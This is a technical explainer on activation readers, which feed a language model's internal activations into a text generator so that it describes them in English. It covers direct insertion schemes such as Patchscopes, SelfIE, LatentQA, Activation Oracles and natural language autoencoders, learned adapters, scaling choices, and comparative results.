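# Conditioning a Text Generator on a Model's Internal Activations

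## The task and its parts

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through many layers of arithmetic, and then predicts the next word. Researchers call the intermediate lists activations. They hold information that may never appear in the model's output, but people can't read them directly. One solution is to have a language model describe them in English. A language model is built to take text as input, not raw vectors from inside a network, so conditioning a text generator on activations means building a way to feed them in.

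Every design has three parts. The *source model* is the network whose activations someone wants to read. The *generator* is the language model that writes the text, and it is often a copy of the source model. The *control component* is whatever carries the activation into the generator or makes the generator's output depend on it. The generator and control component together form an *activation reader*. These terms are not standard. Researchers may also call the reader a verbalizer, a decoder or an oracle, and the source model a target, a donor or a subject.

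### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and then sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings information to each position from that position and earlier ones, and a small feed-forward network (MLP) then processes each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector it received. Each adds its result to it. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write this, with h^ℓ for the vectors after layer ℓ, as

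ĥ^ℓ = h^(ℓ−1) + attention(h^(ℓ−1))

h^ℓ = ĥ^ℓ + MLP(ĥ^ℓ)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The *residual stream* is the running vector that every layer adds to. Each token position has its own, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it as the transformer's main communication channel. An *activation* is the vector that the network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. Readers mostly take activations from the residual stream. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers,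 counting only the state after each layer.

Attention in these models is limited to the current token and earlier ones, so the activation at a given token can reflect the text up to and including that token, but nothing after it. The end of a passage is therefore a natural place to read the activation.

Lindsey and colleagues gave one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 3.5, the prompt "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. They found that at the line break, before writing the second line, the model already represents possible end rhymes, including "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used the same prompt with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They took the activation at the line break, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers,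 and gave that one vector to a reader.

### From p(y) to p(y | h, q)

An ordinary language model assigns a probability to a text y by multiplying next-token probabilities:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

A reader does *conditional generation*. It samples from p(y | h, q), where h is one or more activations and q is an optional question such as "What is this text about?". The probability of y is still a product of next-token probabilities, but each one now also depends on h and q. If there is no particular question, a fixed instruction to describe the vector replaces q.

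The right-hand side deliberately omits the source text, because a generator that could see the couplet would simply summarise it. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) points out that separating the activation from its original prompt guarantees that nothing further from that prompt can reach the answer. However, the generator's own computation can still add to what it received, so the answer does not prove that the activation held all of that information.

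The reader produced several short paragraphs for the carrot activation. They describe a limerick-like or playful verse with an upcoming punchline, an animal, a carrot being grabbed, and "rabbit" as the likely end of the next line. They also mention three things that are not in the prompt: a header reading "Foolish poetry!", a person asking for help with rhymes, and a sentence about painting in a white jacket.

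This one short text mixes a correct report of the input (the carrot), a claim about something the model had not yet written (the rabbit) and invention. The rabbit is the interesting part and the hardest to judge, because the activation may encode a planned rhyme, or it may encode only a carrot, a verse and the sound of "grab it". In the second case, the generator could have added the rabbit itself, since it has learned as much about rabbits as the source model has.

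### Why text, when cheaper instruments exist

Researchers were using probes to read activations long before they had models that describe activations in text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to answer one preset question. Probes are usually linear, and *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) gives this form as a logistic regression, P(yes | h) = σ(h · w), where h is the activation vector, w is a learned weight vector, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose the question and collect labelled examples before training starts.

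A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space without labels. It is trained to reconstruct each activation closely as a weighted sum of a few of these directions, called features. The features come without names. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that a person or another model still has to work out what each feature means from the examples that activate it most, and that the dictionary cannot express a concept it does not span.

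On the carrot activation, a probe for verse might well return a number close to 1, but an auditor would learn nothing about rabbits from it. Somebody would have to suspect rabbits already to think of using a probe for them. A sparse autoencoder might turn up one feature for rhyme and another for small animals, if its dictionary contained them, and the auditor would have to connect the two.

Text is not always the better tool, however. Chen and colleagues tested their untrained reader on descriptions of a simulated game world, where it had to choose which of two states an object was in. It did about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled samples. This saves some labelling, but the accuracy is not impressive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that probes and sparse autoencoders are presumably less able to make things up than a full language model, because they are simple operations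 on the activation. Their reader also generates around 500 tokens for each activation, so it can't be run on everything. A probe is hard to beat when the question is known in advance and labels are available, so the argument for text rests on cases where researchers don't yet know what to ask.

### Four schemes

*Direct insertion* reserves a placeholder position in the generator's prompt and either replaces the vector there with the activation or adds the activation to it. It suits a generator that is a copy of the source model, since the two have the same vector width and may represent information in much the same way.

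A *learned adapter* is a small trained network that maps the activation into one or more soft tokens, which are continuous vectors that the generator receives as if they were word embeddings. The adapter lets a generator describe activations from a source model of another size or family. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), for example, Qwen generators describe activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models.

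A *separate control network* runs beside the generator and adds its output to the generator's internal vectors. The output typically passes through gates, which are learned multipliers that start at zero so that the control network has no effect on the generator when training begins. The best-known example is ControlNet, which steers image generators.

*Sampling with scoring* controls the output from outside the generator. The generator proposes many texts, and an outer loop runs each one through the source model and keeps those that produce nearly the same activation. In *InversionView* (2024), by Huang, Panwar and colleagues, the texts are possible inputs to the source model rather than descriptions of the activation, so a researcher learns what the activation encodes by looking at what the kept texts have in common.

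Builders can combine these. The generator in *InversionView*, for instance, already receives the activation through its attention heads before any scoring happens.

In any scheme, the builder must decide which weights training may change. *Frozen weights* are those that training does not change. Error signals can still pass back through a frozen generator to an adapter in front of it, so the adapter can learn while the generator stays the same.

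*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is a middle course between freezing a model and retraining all of it. The method, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

output = Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, A might have 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Training then adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so the modified model initially behaves exactly like the original. An activation reader therefore starts with a generator that can already write English and only has to learn to use an unfamiliar kind of input.

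*Cross-attention* is a way of letting one sequence of vectors draw on another. In ordinary self-attention, each position computes a query, compares it with the keys of positions in its own sequence, and takes an average of their values, weighted by how well query and key match. Cross-attention takes the keys and values from somewhere else:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

with Q computed from the generator's (or adapter's) own vectors, K and V from the activations, and d the length of a key. One of the two adapter designs in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses it. There is a catch when h is a single vector. With one key there is nothing to choose between, the softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever the query, and every position receives the same thing. Cross-attention becomes selective only with several activations, or with one activation spread over several vectors.

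### How the field got here

Researchers tried to steer text generators before they used them to read activations. In an early method, control codes, developers trained a generator on texts that each began with a tag naming a genre or topic, then typed the tag to get that kind of text. *Towards Neural Programming Interfaces* (2020) instead used a second, specialised network to alter the hidden activations of the language model GPT-2, in order to change its choice of nouns or keep it off a topic without permanently changing its weights. In both cases the developer knew what the signal meant and wanted the text to match it.

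The other half of the idea came from image captioning. A captioning system feeds features from a vision network into a language model, which describes what they contain. Visual question answering adds a question, which gives p(y | h, q), where h is the image features. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) name visual question answering as the inspiration for *LatentQA*, and the adapters in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* also follow designs from vision-language models. The analogy fails when it comes to checking the output, because anyone can compare a caption with the photograph, but nobody can tell whether an activation contains a rabbit by looking at it.

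*Patchscopes* and *SelfIE*, which appeared almost together in 2024, were the first general attempts to patch language-model activations into prompts. Both take a vector from one run of a model and insert it at a placeholder in another run, whose prompt asks for a repetition, a summary or some facts. In their basic form, neither involves any training. Pan and colleagues, whose work was circulating by 2024, before its conference publication, found this approach brittle because activations from the middle of a network are distributed differently from the embeddings a generator normally takes as input. They fine-tuned the generator on questions about activations with known answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) broadened the training mixture to about a million examples.

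Natural language autoencoders, the method behind the carrot reading, followed in May 2026. They replaced labelled answers with a test of whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the text. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

### Getting in, being used, being true

A scheme works only if the signal reaches the generator, the generator uses it, and the resulting text is true of the source model. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee meeting the next.

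A text generator can fail to use an activation vector even when the vector is inserted at the right position. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from a plain copy of the source model, the output was nonsense because that copy had never been trained on mid-network activations in place of word embeddings.

Failure to use the activation is harder to notice, because the text may still be fluent. In the extreme case, p(y | h, q) equals p(y | q), and the generator answers the question from general knowledge. More often, the activation determines a few words and the generator fills in the rest from patterns learned in training. Chen and colleagues give the example of a generator that writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", where the activation may have contributed only the mountain. To address this, they compare the probability of each word with and without the activation.

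Truth is the hardest of the three, partly because the word covers several things. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates truths about the input, the hidden state, and the process the model is carrying out. Anyone can check a claim about the input, such as that the prompt mentions a carrot. The transcript isn't enough to check whether the vector at the line break encodes "rabbit", which is a claim about the state, or whether the model is *planning* to end on "rabbit", which is a claim about the process. An intervention can help test such claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the reader's text to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the source model's activations at the line break. The couplet then tended to end on "mouse" or "house", though the steering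 succeeded only about half the time.

Rebuilding an activation from a text does not establish that the text describes it correctly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can carry enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. Denamganaï tested one released reader, scoring each text by how closely the activation rebuilt from it matched the original. The reader's own account scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent texts altered to make one false claim about the input, it scored higher only 60.2% of the time (sample of 35, standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

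## Inserting the activation directly into the generator

Direct insertion is the simplest of the four schemes. Once the activation is in the placeholder position, or slot, every later position can attend to it as it would to any other word in the prompt. The insertion adds no parameters, though many builders also fine-tune the generator to make better use of the vector.

### Replacing the vector in the slot

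Let v be an activation from some layer of the source model. Let h_s^k be the generator's vector at the placeholder position s after layer k, with k = 0 for the embedding. Replacement sets

h_s^k ← v

and the layers above k then run normally. At k = 0 the activation takes the place of a word's embedding, so the generator receives a "word" that is in no vocabulary.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues write the rule more generally as h_s^k ← f(v), where f is an optional map from one model's vector space to the other's. In the simplest case f leaves v unchanged, and the builder only has to choose the prompt, the slot's position, the generator and the layer k. If k is the last layer, only the final matrix acts on v, producing a set of next-token scores. This setting reproduces an older method called the logit lens.

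The prompts in *Patchscopes* rely on ordinary text completion. To test whether the country's largest city can be extracted from a vector taken at "States" in "United States", *Patchscopes* runs the generator on "The largest city in x" with the vector in place of x and checks whether the continuation mentions New York City. Another prompt lists a few arbitrary tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and ends with a slot for the vector, so the natural continuation is to name whatever the slot holds. For longer answers, the prompt gives three names with short descriptions and then the slot, which leads the generator to write a description.

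Chen and colleagues used the chat model LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. The user's message in their prompt consists of five copies of a placeholder, and they replaced all five at layer 3 with the same vector, which can come from any layer. The assistant's reply already begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:", so the generator only has to finish it.

Pan and colleagues read activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, near the middle, and insert them at layer 0 of a fine-tuned copy. Their prompt is the activations followed by a question, such as "How will the assistant speak?" They chose both layers in a sweep. They think these layers work best because the middle layers hold the richest meaning and inserting early gives the generator the most layers to process the activations.

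The natural language autoencoder's reader also replaces an embedding, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale the activation to a fixed length α:

h_s^0 ← α · v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length, or norm, of v. Their prompt casts the generator as an AI researcher studying activation vectors, sets the slot between tags labelled "concept", and asks for four or five snippets of text describing the vector.

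### Adding to the vector in the slot

Karvonen and colleagues keep the slot's own vector and add the activation to it, after the generator's second layer:

h_s′ = h_s + ‖h_s‖ · v / ‖v‖

The inserted vector takes its direction from the activation and its length from the vector already in the slot. Their placeholder is a question mark. For two activations from layer 18 of a model that has just processed a film review, the prompt could be "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" In training they took activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the source model, and for most tests only from the halfway point.

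They started with replacement, as in LatentQA, but gave it up because the vectors at the placeholder positions grew during training before they reached the insertion point. The growth was 20-fold when the insertion came after the first layer and 100,000-fold when it came after the second. The larger figure appeared in all the open model families they tried, and they do not give a cause. Replacement can still work, as in their own version for Claude Haiku 3.5, which replaces the vector at layer 0 and scales it by a constant, with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

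The choice between the first and second layer mattered less. On Llama-3.3-70B, inserting at the second layer instead of the first lowered training loss by about 10% and raised scores on three tests by 1–11%. On Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it did not significantly change the loss.

| Reader | Reads from | Writes to | Rule | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) | any layer | any layer, often the same one | replace | untrained |
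| SelfIE (Chen and colleagues) | any layer | layer 3 | replace, in five slots | untrained |
| LatentQA (Pan and colleagues) | layer 15 | layer 0 | replace | fine-tuned |
| Activation Oracles (Karvonen and colleagues) | 25%, 50% or 75% depth | after the second layer | add, at the slot's norm | fine-tuned |
| Autoencoder reader (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | one middle-to-late layer | embedding | replace, at fixed length α | fine-tuned |

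Rescaling lets a reader accept ordinary activations, differences between activations, and sparse autoencoder features at the same strength, without separate calibration for each. However, dividing by ‖v‖ discards the activation's length, so two activations that point the same way produce the same text distribution even if one is twice as long. If the source model uses length to encode how strongly something is present, neither the Activation Oracle nor the autoencoder's reader can recover that information.

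### Why an early layer can't use a late vector

During ordinary training, a generator's fourth layer processes only vectors that the first three layers have produced. An activation from layer 40 typically has a different length and direction, so the fourth layer has not been trained on inputs like it. This distribution shift is why an untrained copy produced nonsense in the autoencoder experiments.

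Chen and colleagues hypothesised that the problem would be mild. The final matrix of a transformer acts on the sum of all the layers' outputs, and they suggest that this leads to one shared representation across layers, so that a vector from one layer keeps its meaning in another. Their game-world test gives this some support. The interpretations recovered 60–80% of the information about an object's state, with more recovered from later layers. But the argument only really covers the final matrix, and is no reason to expect that the attention heads in layer 4 can use a direction that normally first appears in layer 40.

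A builder can avoid the mismatch by inserting the activation at the same layer number it came from, so that the layers above receive the kind of vector they normally process. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this with Vicuna 13B to see how the model's representation of a name develops across layers. They took the vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive early layers and had the generator describe it. The generator described a country in the United Kingdom when given the vector from layer 1 or 2, which fits "Wales" alone. It described a title held by queens when given the vector from layer 4, and Diana herself when given the one from layer 6.

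Across 400 names, the match with Wikipedia's descriptions improved over the first five layers and then slowly declined. The insertion method itself may cause the decline. Inserting the activation at layer 9 leaves the placeholder x in the slot for layers 1 to 8, where every later token can attend to it. The generator then receives both the name and the letter x from the same position. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest this contamination as a possible explanation, and some of their sample outputs fit it. It only affects answers longer than one token, because the first token comes from the slot position itself.

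Late insertion also leaves fewer layers to turn the vector into an answer. With an untrained generator, there is therefore a trade-off between a mismatch in the early layers and contamination in the later ones. Fine-tuning largely removes this trade-off because the generator can learn to handle the mismatch, so the trained readers all insert the vector in early layers.

### Overwritten or swamped

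The length of the inserted vector matters because each layer adds to the vector it received. Suppose the activation goes in with length a, and the early layers then add updates of total length u at right angles to it. The cosine between the resulting vector and the original activation, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, is

cosine = a / √(a² + u²)

If u = 10, an activation of length 10 ends up with a cosine of 0.71, so half of the squared length in the slot comes from something other than the activation. At length 100 the cosine is 0.995, and the activation is almost unchanged. At length 1 the cosine is only 0.10, and the early layers have effectively overwritten the activation.

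The example treats u as fixed. This is a reasonable approximation for models such as Llama, which rescale the vector to a standard size before each attention and MLP step, so the size of an update depends mostly on the vector's direction, not its length. Real updates are not all at right angles to the activation, and some may reinforce or cancel it.

With norm-matched addition, by contrast, the sum has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the activation if the slot's vector and the activation are at right angles, however long the slot's vector is. If that vector has length 10 and later layers add another 10 at right angles to both, the cosine falls to 10/√300, or 0.58. The formula has no setting that would bring the cosine near 0.995. Activation Oracles work anyway, so a trained generator can evidently use an activation that is mixed with other vectors. One likely reason is that the placeholder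 is always the same question mark, so it contributes much the same vector every time and the generator can learn to discount it.

A vector that is too long causes the opposite problem. Attention adds information from earlier words in the prompt to the slot, such as the layer number in an Activation Oracle's prompt, but an update of length 10 barely changes a vector of length 100. If later words attend heavily to the unfamiliar vector, they also receive less information from the instruction, and the generator may write about the vector's topic without answering the question.

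### Choosing the scale

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their reader was sensitive to α, and they used a cheap training experiment to choose it. For each candidate value they fine-tuned the reader twice, once on activations paired with the correct texts and once on randomised pairs. They then compared the final losses:

gap(α) = final loss on randomised pairs − final loss on correct pairs

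and kept the α with the largest gap. (Their appendix prints the two losses in the opposite order, but a larger gap is only desirable this way round.)

The randomised run can learn what the descriptions generally look like, but not which description belongs to which activation. Any further drop in loss on the correct pairs must therefore come from the activation. With unlimited data and perfect training, this gap in loss would equal the mutual information between activation and text, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the previous section's terms, the gap measures how far p(y | h, q) is from p(y | q). It would be zero for a fluent generator that ignores the inserted activation.

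Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a longer inserted vector can shift the loss substantially before any training, which makes scales harder to compare by this measure. They chose α during supervised training and did not retune it for the reinforcement learning that followed, so the best value for the finished reader may differ.

From sweeps across several open models, they derived a rule of thumb that sets α to roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, measured over a large corpus. Rescaling to this length lengthens about three-quarters of activations and shortens the rest. The inserted vector is far longer than a typical embedding, but its length is ordinary for the layer the activation came from.

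It is less clear why such a large α works. They hypothesize that the vector passes through the early layers relatively unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights already suit it, much as in the example with length 100, but they say they have not studied the mechanism carefully. A direct test would track the cosine between the slot's vector and the activation through the layers at several values of α, and check whether the loss gap changes with it. Norm-matched addition also works, which suggests that keeping the vector unchanged through the early layers is at most one way to make a reader work.

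The right length is also not enough by itself. Chen et al. and Ghandeharioun et al. usually insert the activation at its natural length, which is already close to the rule of thumb, but their untrained generators still perform poorly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried passing the activation through a learned affine map, Av + b, before inserting it. The matrix A can rotate the vector and stretch some directions more than others, which scaling by a single number α cannot do. The map helped slightly in informal experiments, and they weakly recommend it for future readers.

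### How far a reader gets without training

An untrained reader takes almost no work to set up. The best results for this approach come from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who compared prompts such as "The largest city in x" with linear probes on 12 tasks, using the model GPT-J. The prompts were significantly more accurate on six tasks, about as accurate on five, and worse on one. They scored 48% at identifying a company's chief executive, compared with 5% for the probe, and 55% at identifying an object's general category, compared with 66%.

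The comparison gives the prompts more of an advantage than it appears to. Half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, so the probes had little training data. The researchers also tried every insertion layer and counted a prompt as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for any of them, while the probe had one guess. An auditor who doesn't already know the answer can't pick the layer that happens to produce it. Almost all the cases where the prompts did worse involved activations from late layers. The researchers attribute this to late layers shifting towards predicting the next word, which makes facts about the current one harder to extract.

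Another of their experiments shows why a correct answer doesn't prove that the activation contained it. They took the vector at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script", inserted it after "The current CEO of", and checked whether the generator named Microsoft's chief executive. On 46 such two-step questions, the method was right 50% of the time, again counting success with any pair of layers. The model was right 20% of the time when it answered the whole question normally. The activation may well have held only "Microsoft", with the generator supplying the name.

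Trained readers do much better on the same kind of material. On questions about a named entity, such as which sport an athlete plays, Pan and colleagues report an average accuracy 38.2 percentage points higher than that of the earlier untrained systems.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares the readers by having them all answer questions about activations from the same model, Qwen3-4B. It scores answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the wording overlaps, in order, with a reference answer. The two untrained readers, SelfIE and Patchscopes, scored 0.064 and 0.065, while an Activation Oracle scored 0.198 and LatentQA scored 0.235. On factual questions, the untrained readers scored about 0.02.

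Part of that gap may come from how the answers are written. A trained reader has learned to give short answers in the expected style, while an untrained one may surround a correct word with extra text and lose most of its score. A second metric, which depends more on meaning than on exact wording, ranks the four readers in the same order but doesn't remove the problem entirely. Karvonen and colleagues saw untrained generators perform near chance on yes-or-no classification and suspected the cause was the prompt format rather than a basic inability. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether adding the vector works better than replacing an activation with it, because Activation Oracles and LatentQA differ in their training data as well as in how they insert the vector.

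This objection applies less to a harder test. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then showed each model only a sentence giving a person's name and asked the generator for a fact that wasn't in the text, such as that person's favourite food. For the open models, untrained generators were right about 5% of the time and fully trained oracles about 14%. Training nearly tripled the accuracy, but the oracles were still wrong about six times out of seven. Some of these errors may come from the fine-tuned models, which often failed reworded questions about the same facts.

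Prompting the generator without further training is often enough for a quick check of which person or place a vector refers to, but the evidence favours training the generator for open-ended questions.

### Strength against fluency

A stronger signal can also damage the text. Karvonen and colleagues describe an earlier tool, the Activation Difference Lens, that combines untrained patching with steering to find out how fine-tuning changed a model. Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output. The tool's developers tuned the steering strength over about 100 runs, because the tool worked best when they pushed the model close to incoherence. An Activation Oracle matched the tool's average score with no tuning for the task.

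Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, measured the trade-off for steering in general. They tried to make models write about 60 concepts, such as colours, in response to neutral requests like "Tell a story". They compared three steering methods with prompting and light fine-tuning on four models, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. Another language model graded each text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, was fluent, and followed the request. The researchers checked 1,200 of these grades by hand and found good agreement on the concept, adequate agreement on fluency, and weaker agreement on following the request.

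Whenever steering introduced the concept, the text became much less fluent and followed the request much less closely, partly because the models repeated themselves. Prompting and fine-tuning introduced concepts with less damage but were worse than steering at removing toxic language. Steering also had much less effect on instruction-tuned models than on base models. If this carries over to reading, inserted activations may have less effect when an untrained reader uses a chat model as its generator, but the study did not test that.

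Macocco and colleagues found that the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) tracked fluency more closely than perplexity, the usual automatic check, which is useful to know when tuning α. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Repetitive text is not surprising, so a generator stuck in a loop can score well.

The rabbit-to-mouse experiment ran into the same limit. When the added vector was at least half as long as the original activation, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, but fewer than 80% of the couplets ended in "mouse" or "house", because some of the text had partly broken down.

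How long the intervention lasts matters as well as how strong it is. Steering methods often change the activations at every generated token, whereas a prompt acts once and leaves its effect to attention. In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked when a change to one existing token could do the work of an extra prompt token. Their answer rests on how attention averages. Let w_t and w_p be the attention weights, before normalisation, of an existing token and an added prompt token, and let x_t and x_p be their value vectors. A single token has the same effect on an attention head as both together if it has

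weight = w_t + w_p

value = (w_t x_t + w_p x_p) / (w_t + w_p)

Moving the existing token's vector part of the way towards the prompt token's vector gives the right value. The token's attention weight then needs a separate correction, along a direction that changes the attention score but not the value. Zhu and Zhu prove that an exact match is possible whenever such a direction exists. The proof covers one attention head at a time and holds the rest of the context fixed. The possible error grows in proportion to how far the query moves from the conditions under which they built the match. Matching several prompt tokens at once is generally harder.

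They then tested the idea on behaviour by steering only a short span, sometimes a single token, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control of continuous steering and did less harm to the models' general abilities. It even influenced the format of a final answer given after a long stretch of reasoning.

A placeholder slot is much closer to this brief intervention than to continuous steering, because it changes only one or a few positions and doesn't intervene on the generated tokens. This may partly explain why trained readers still write fluent paragraphs when given vectors with far larger norms than a normal embedding. Neither study tested activation readers, though, so a builder still has to sweep α and should track the output's type-token ratio alongside the loss gap.

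## Translating the activation with a learned adapter

Direct insertion requires a generator whose vectors are as wide as the activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers at each position and Qwen3-4B has 2,560, so a Llama activation doesn't fit into a Qwen prompt. Equal widths wouldn't be enough, because two models from different families needn't use the same direction for "carrot", and even within one model, a late-layer vector is unlike those the early layers normally process. An adapter learns from examples how to translate the activation into vectors the generator can use.

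One way to train the adapter is to run both models on the same texts and fit a map from one model's vectors to the other's. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried this with a linear map from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. After normalisation, the mapped vectors had a cosine of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. They then inserted the mapped vectors into the larger model while it answered multi-step reasoning questions. Adding them with a small weight made no clear difference, but replacing the model's own vectors with them made its answers worse, even when the new vectors had the right length.

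A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error about a quarter as long as the vector, and that error may have removed the useful information. The smaller model's state may also have contained nothing the larger one lacked. This is only one experiment on one pair of small models, but it is a reason to train adapters on the generator's text rather than on how closely the vectors match. The adapters in the readers below are all trained this way.

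### Two adapter designs

The simpler design is a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP). Suppose the activation h has width d_s, the generator's word embeddings have width d_g, and the builder wants n soft tokens. Then

z = GELU(W₁ · LN(h) + b₁)

(x₁, …, x_n) = reshape(W₂z + b₂)

LN rescales the activation to a standard size, so this adapter loses the activation's length, as the rescaled readers in the previous section do. GELU is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. W₁ has m rows and d_s columns, and W₂ has n × d_g rows and m columns, where m is a hidden width that the builder chooses. The reshape splits the output into the n soft tokens.

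*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a shortcut to this design. It forms each soft token by adding the MLP's output, scaled by a learned gate, to a linear transformation of the activation. The activation can therefore always reach the generator without passing through the MLP.

The *Q-Former*, a design from vision-language models, uses cross-attention. It first multiplies the activation by a matrix to produce M different vectors of width d_g, called context slots, so that cross-attention has more than one vector to attend to. It also has n learned query vectors, which are the same for every activation. In each block, every query attends to the M slots, the block adds the result to the query, and a small feed-forward network processes the sum. The n queries output by the last block are the soft tokens.

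The two designs grow very differently with n. With a source width of 1,000, a generator width of 500 and 8 soft tokens, and counting only the large matrices, an MLP with a hidden width of 2,000 has 2 million weights in W₁ and 2,000 × 4,000 = 8 million in W₂, for a total of 10 million. A Q-Former with 8 context slots uses 4 million weights to make them. Each block adds 1 million for attention and 2 million for the feed-forward network, so with two blocks the total is also 10 million.

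With 64 soft tokens, W₂ grows to 64 million weights and the MLP to 66 million. The Q-Former gains only 56 queries, which is 28,000 numbers. Putting a narrow layer, or *bottleneck*, of width 500 in front of W₂ would cut the MLP from 66 million weights to 19 million.

### Training the adapter in two stages

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* is the most thorough test of these designs on language models. In its main configuration, Qwen3-4B describes activations from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The adapter is a Q-Former with 8 context slots, two blocks, 64 soft tokens and about 241 million parameters.

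Stage 1 trains only the adapter. The researchers run the source model on a text, take the activation at token i, and train the adapter so that the frozen generator reproduces the text up to that token:

loss = −1/(i+1) · Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | x₁, …, x_n, t₀, …, tⱼ₋₁), for j = 0 to i

The roughly 357,000 training texts include Wikipedia entries, news, tweets, scientific abstracts and chatbot requests. During training, the generator predicts each word from the activation and the correct earlier words. The activation therefore matters most for words that are hard to predict from the earlier ones, such as names.

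Stage 2 trains the adapter further, together with a LoRA on the generator, using about 951,000 questions and answers that Qwen3-14B wrote from the source texts. In questions about Wikipedia entries, it had to write "this person" or "this place" instead of the name to avoid revealing the answer. The loss counts only the answer's tokens. When the researchers skipped stage 1 and began stage 2 with a random adapter, answer quality got worse on all their measures.

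No text in training or testing is longer than 64 tokens. Auditors will often want to read an activation from the end of a conversation thousands of tokens long, and these results provide little evidence about that case. Performance may be worse there, because in *Rep2Text* the generator recovered only about half the tokens of a 16-token passage from its last activation, and a smaller share as passages got longer. It preserved the general meaning better than the exact tokens.

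### Comparing the adapters

The adapter experiments in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* also vary the size of the LoRA, which has a large effect, so the table includes only runs with a 132-million-parameter LoRA. Validation loss is the average loss per answer token on held-out questions (lower is better).

| Adapter | Soft tokens | Adapter parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no bottleneck | 64 | 860M | 1.6738 |
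| MLP, bottleneck 1,024 | 64 | 195M | 1.6798 |
| MLP, bottleneck 2,048 | 64 | 367M | 1.6818 |
| MLP, bottleneck 3,072 | 64 | 540M | 1.6880 |
| MLP, bottleneck 3,072 | 8 | 100M | 1.6833 |
| MLP, bottleneck 3,072 | 16 | 163M | 1.6921 |
| MLP, bottleneck 3,072 | 128 | 1,044M | 1.7407 |
| Q-Former, two blocks | 64 | 241M | 1.6388 |

A bottleneck should discard information, because a narrower layer can't pass on everything in a wider one. The researchers conclude that it does because the run without a bottleneck has the lowest loss of the MLPs. However, the narrowest bottleneck does better than the two wider ones, when it should do worst if lost information were the main problem. The comparison is also confounded, because removing the bottleneck removes a whole layer and adds hundreds of millions of parameters. One MLP run, v0-4, used learning rates five times higher than most of the others. If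 that is the run without a bottleneck, which seems likely from the numbering, the learning rate is another confounder.

Surplus soft tokens are a more plausible problem. With 128 tokens, twice as many as the longest input has, the loss rises to 1.7407. The fair comparison is with the 64-token run, which has a loss of 1.6880. The paper describes all the soft-token runs as having no bottleneck, but their parameter counts only fit a bottleneck of 3,072. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens add redundancy or noise and make the adapter harder to train. They recommend using about as many soft tokens as the longest input has, but their results don't support using that many, since 8 tokens did slightly better than 64 with less than a fifth of the parameters.

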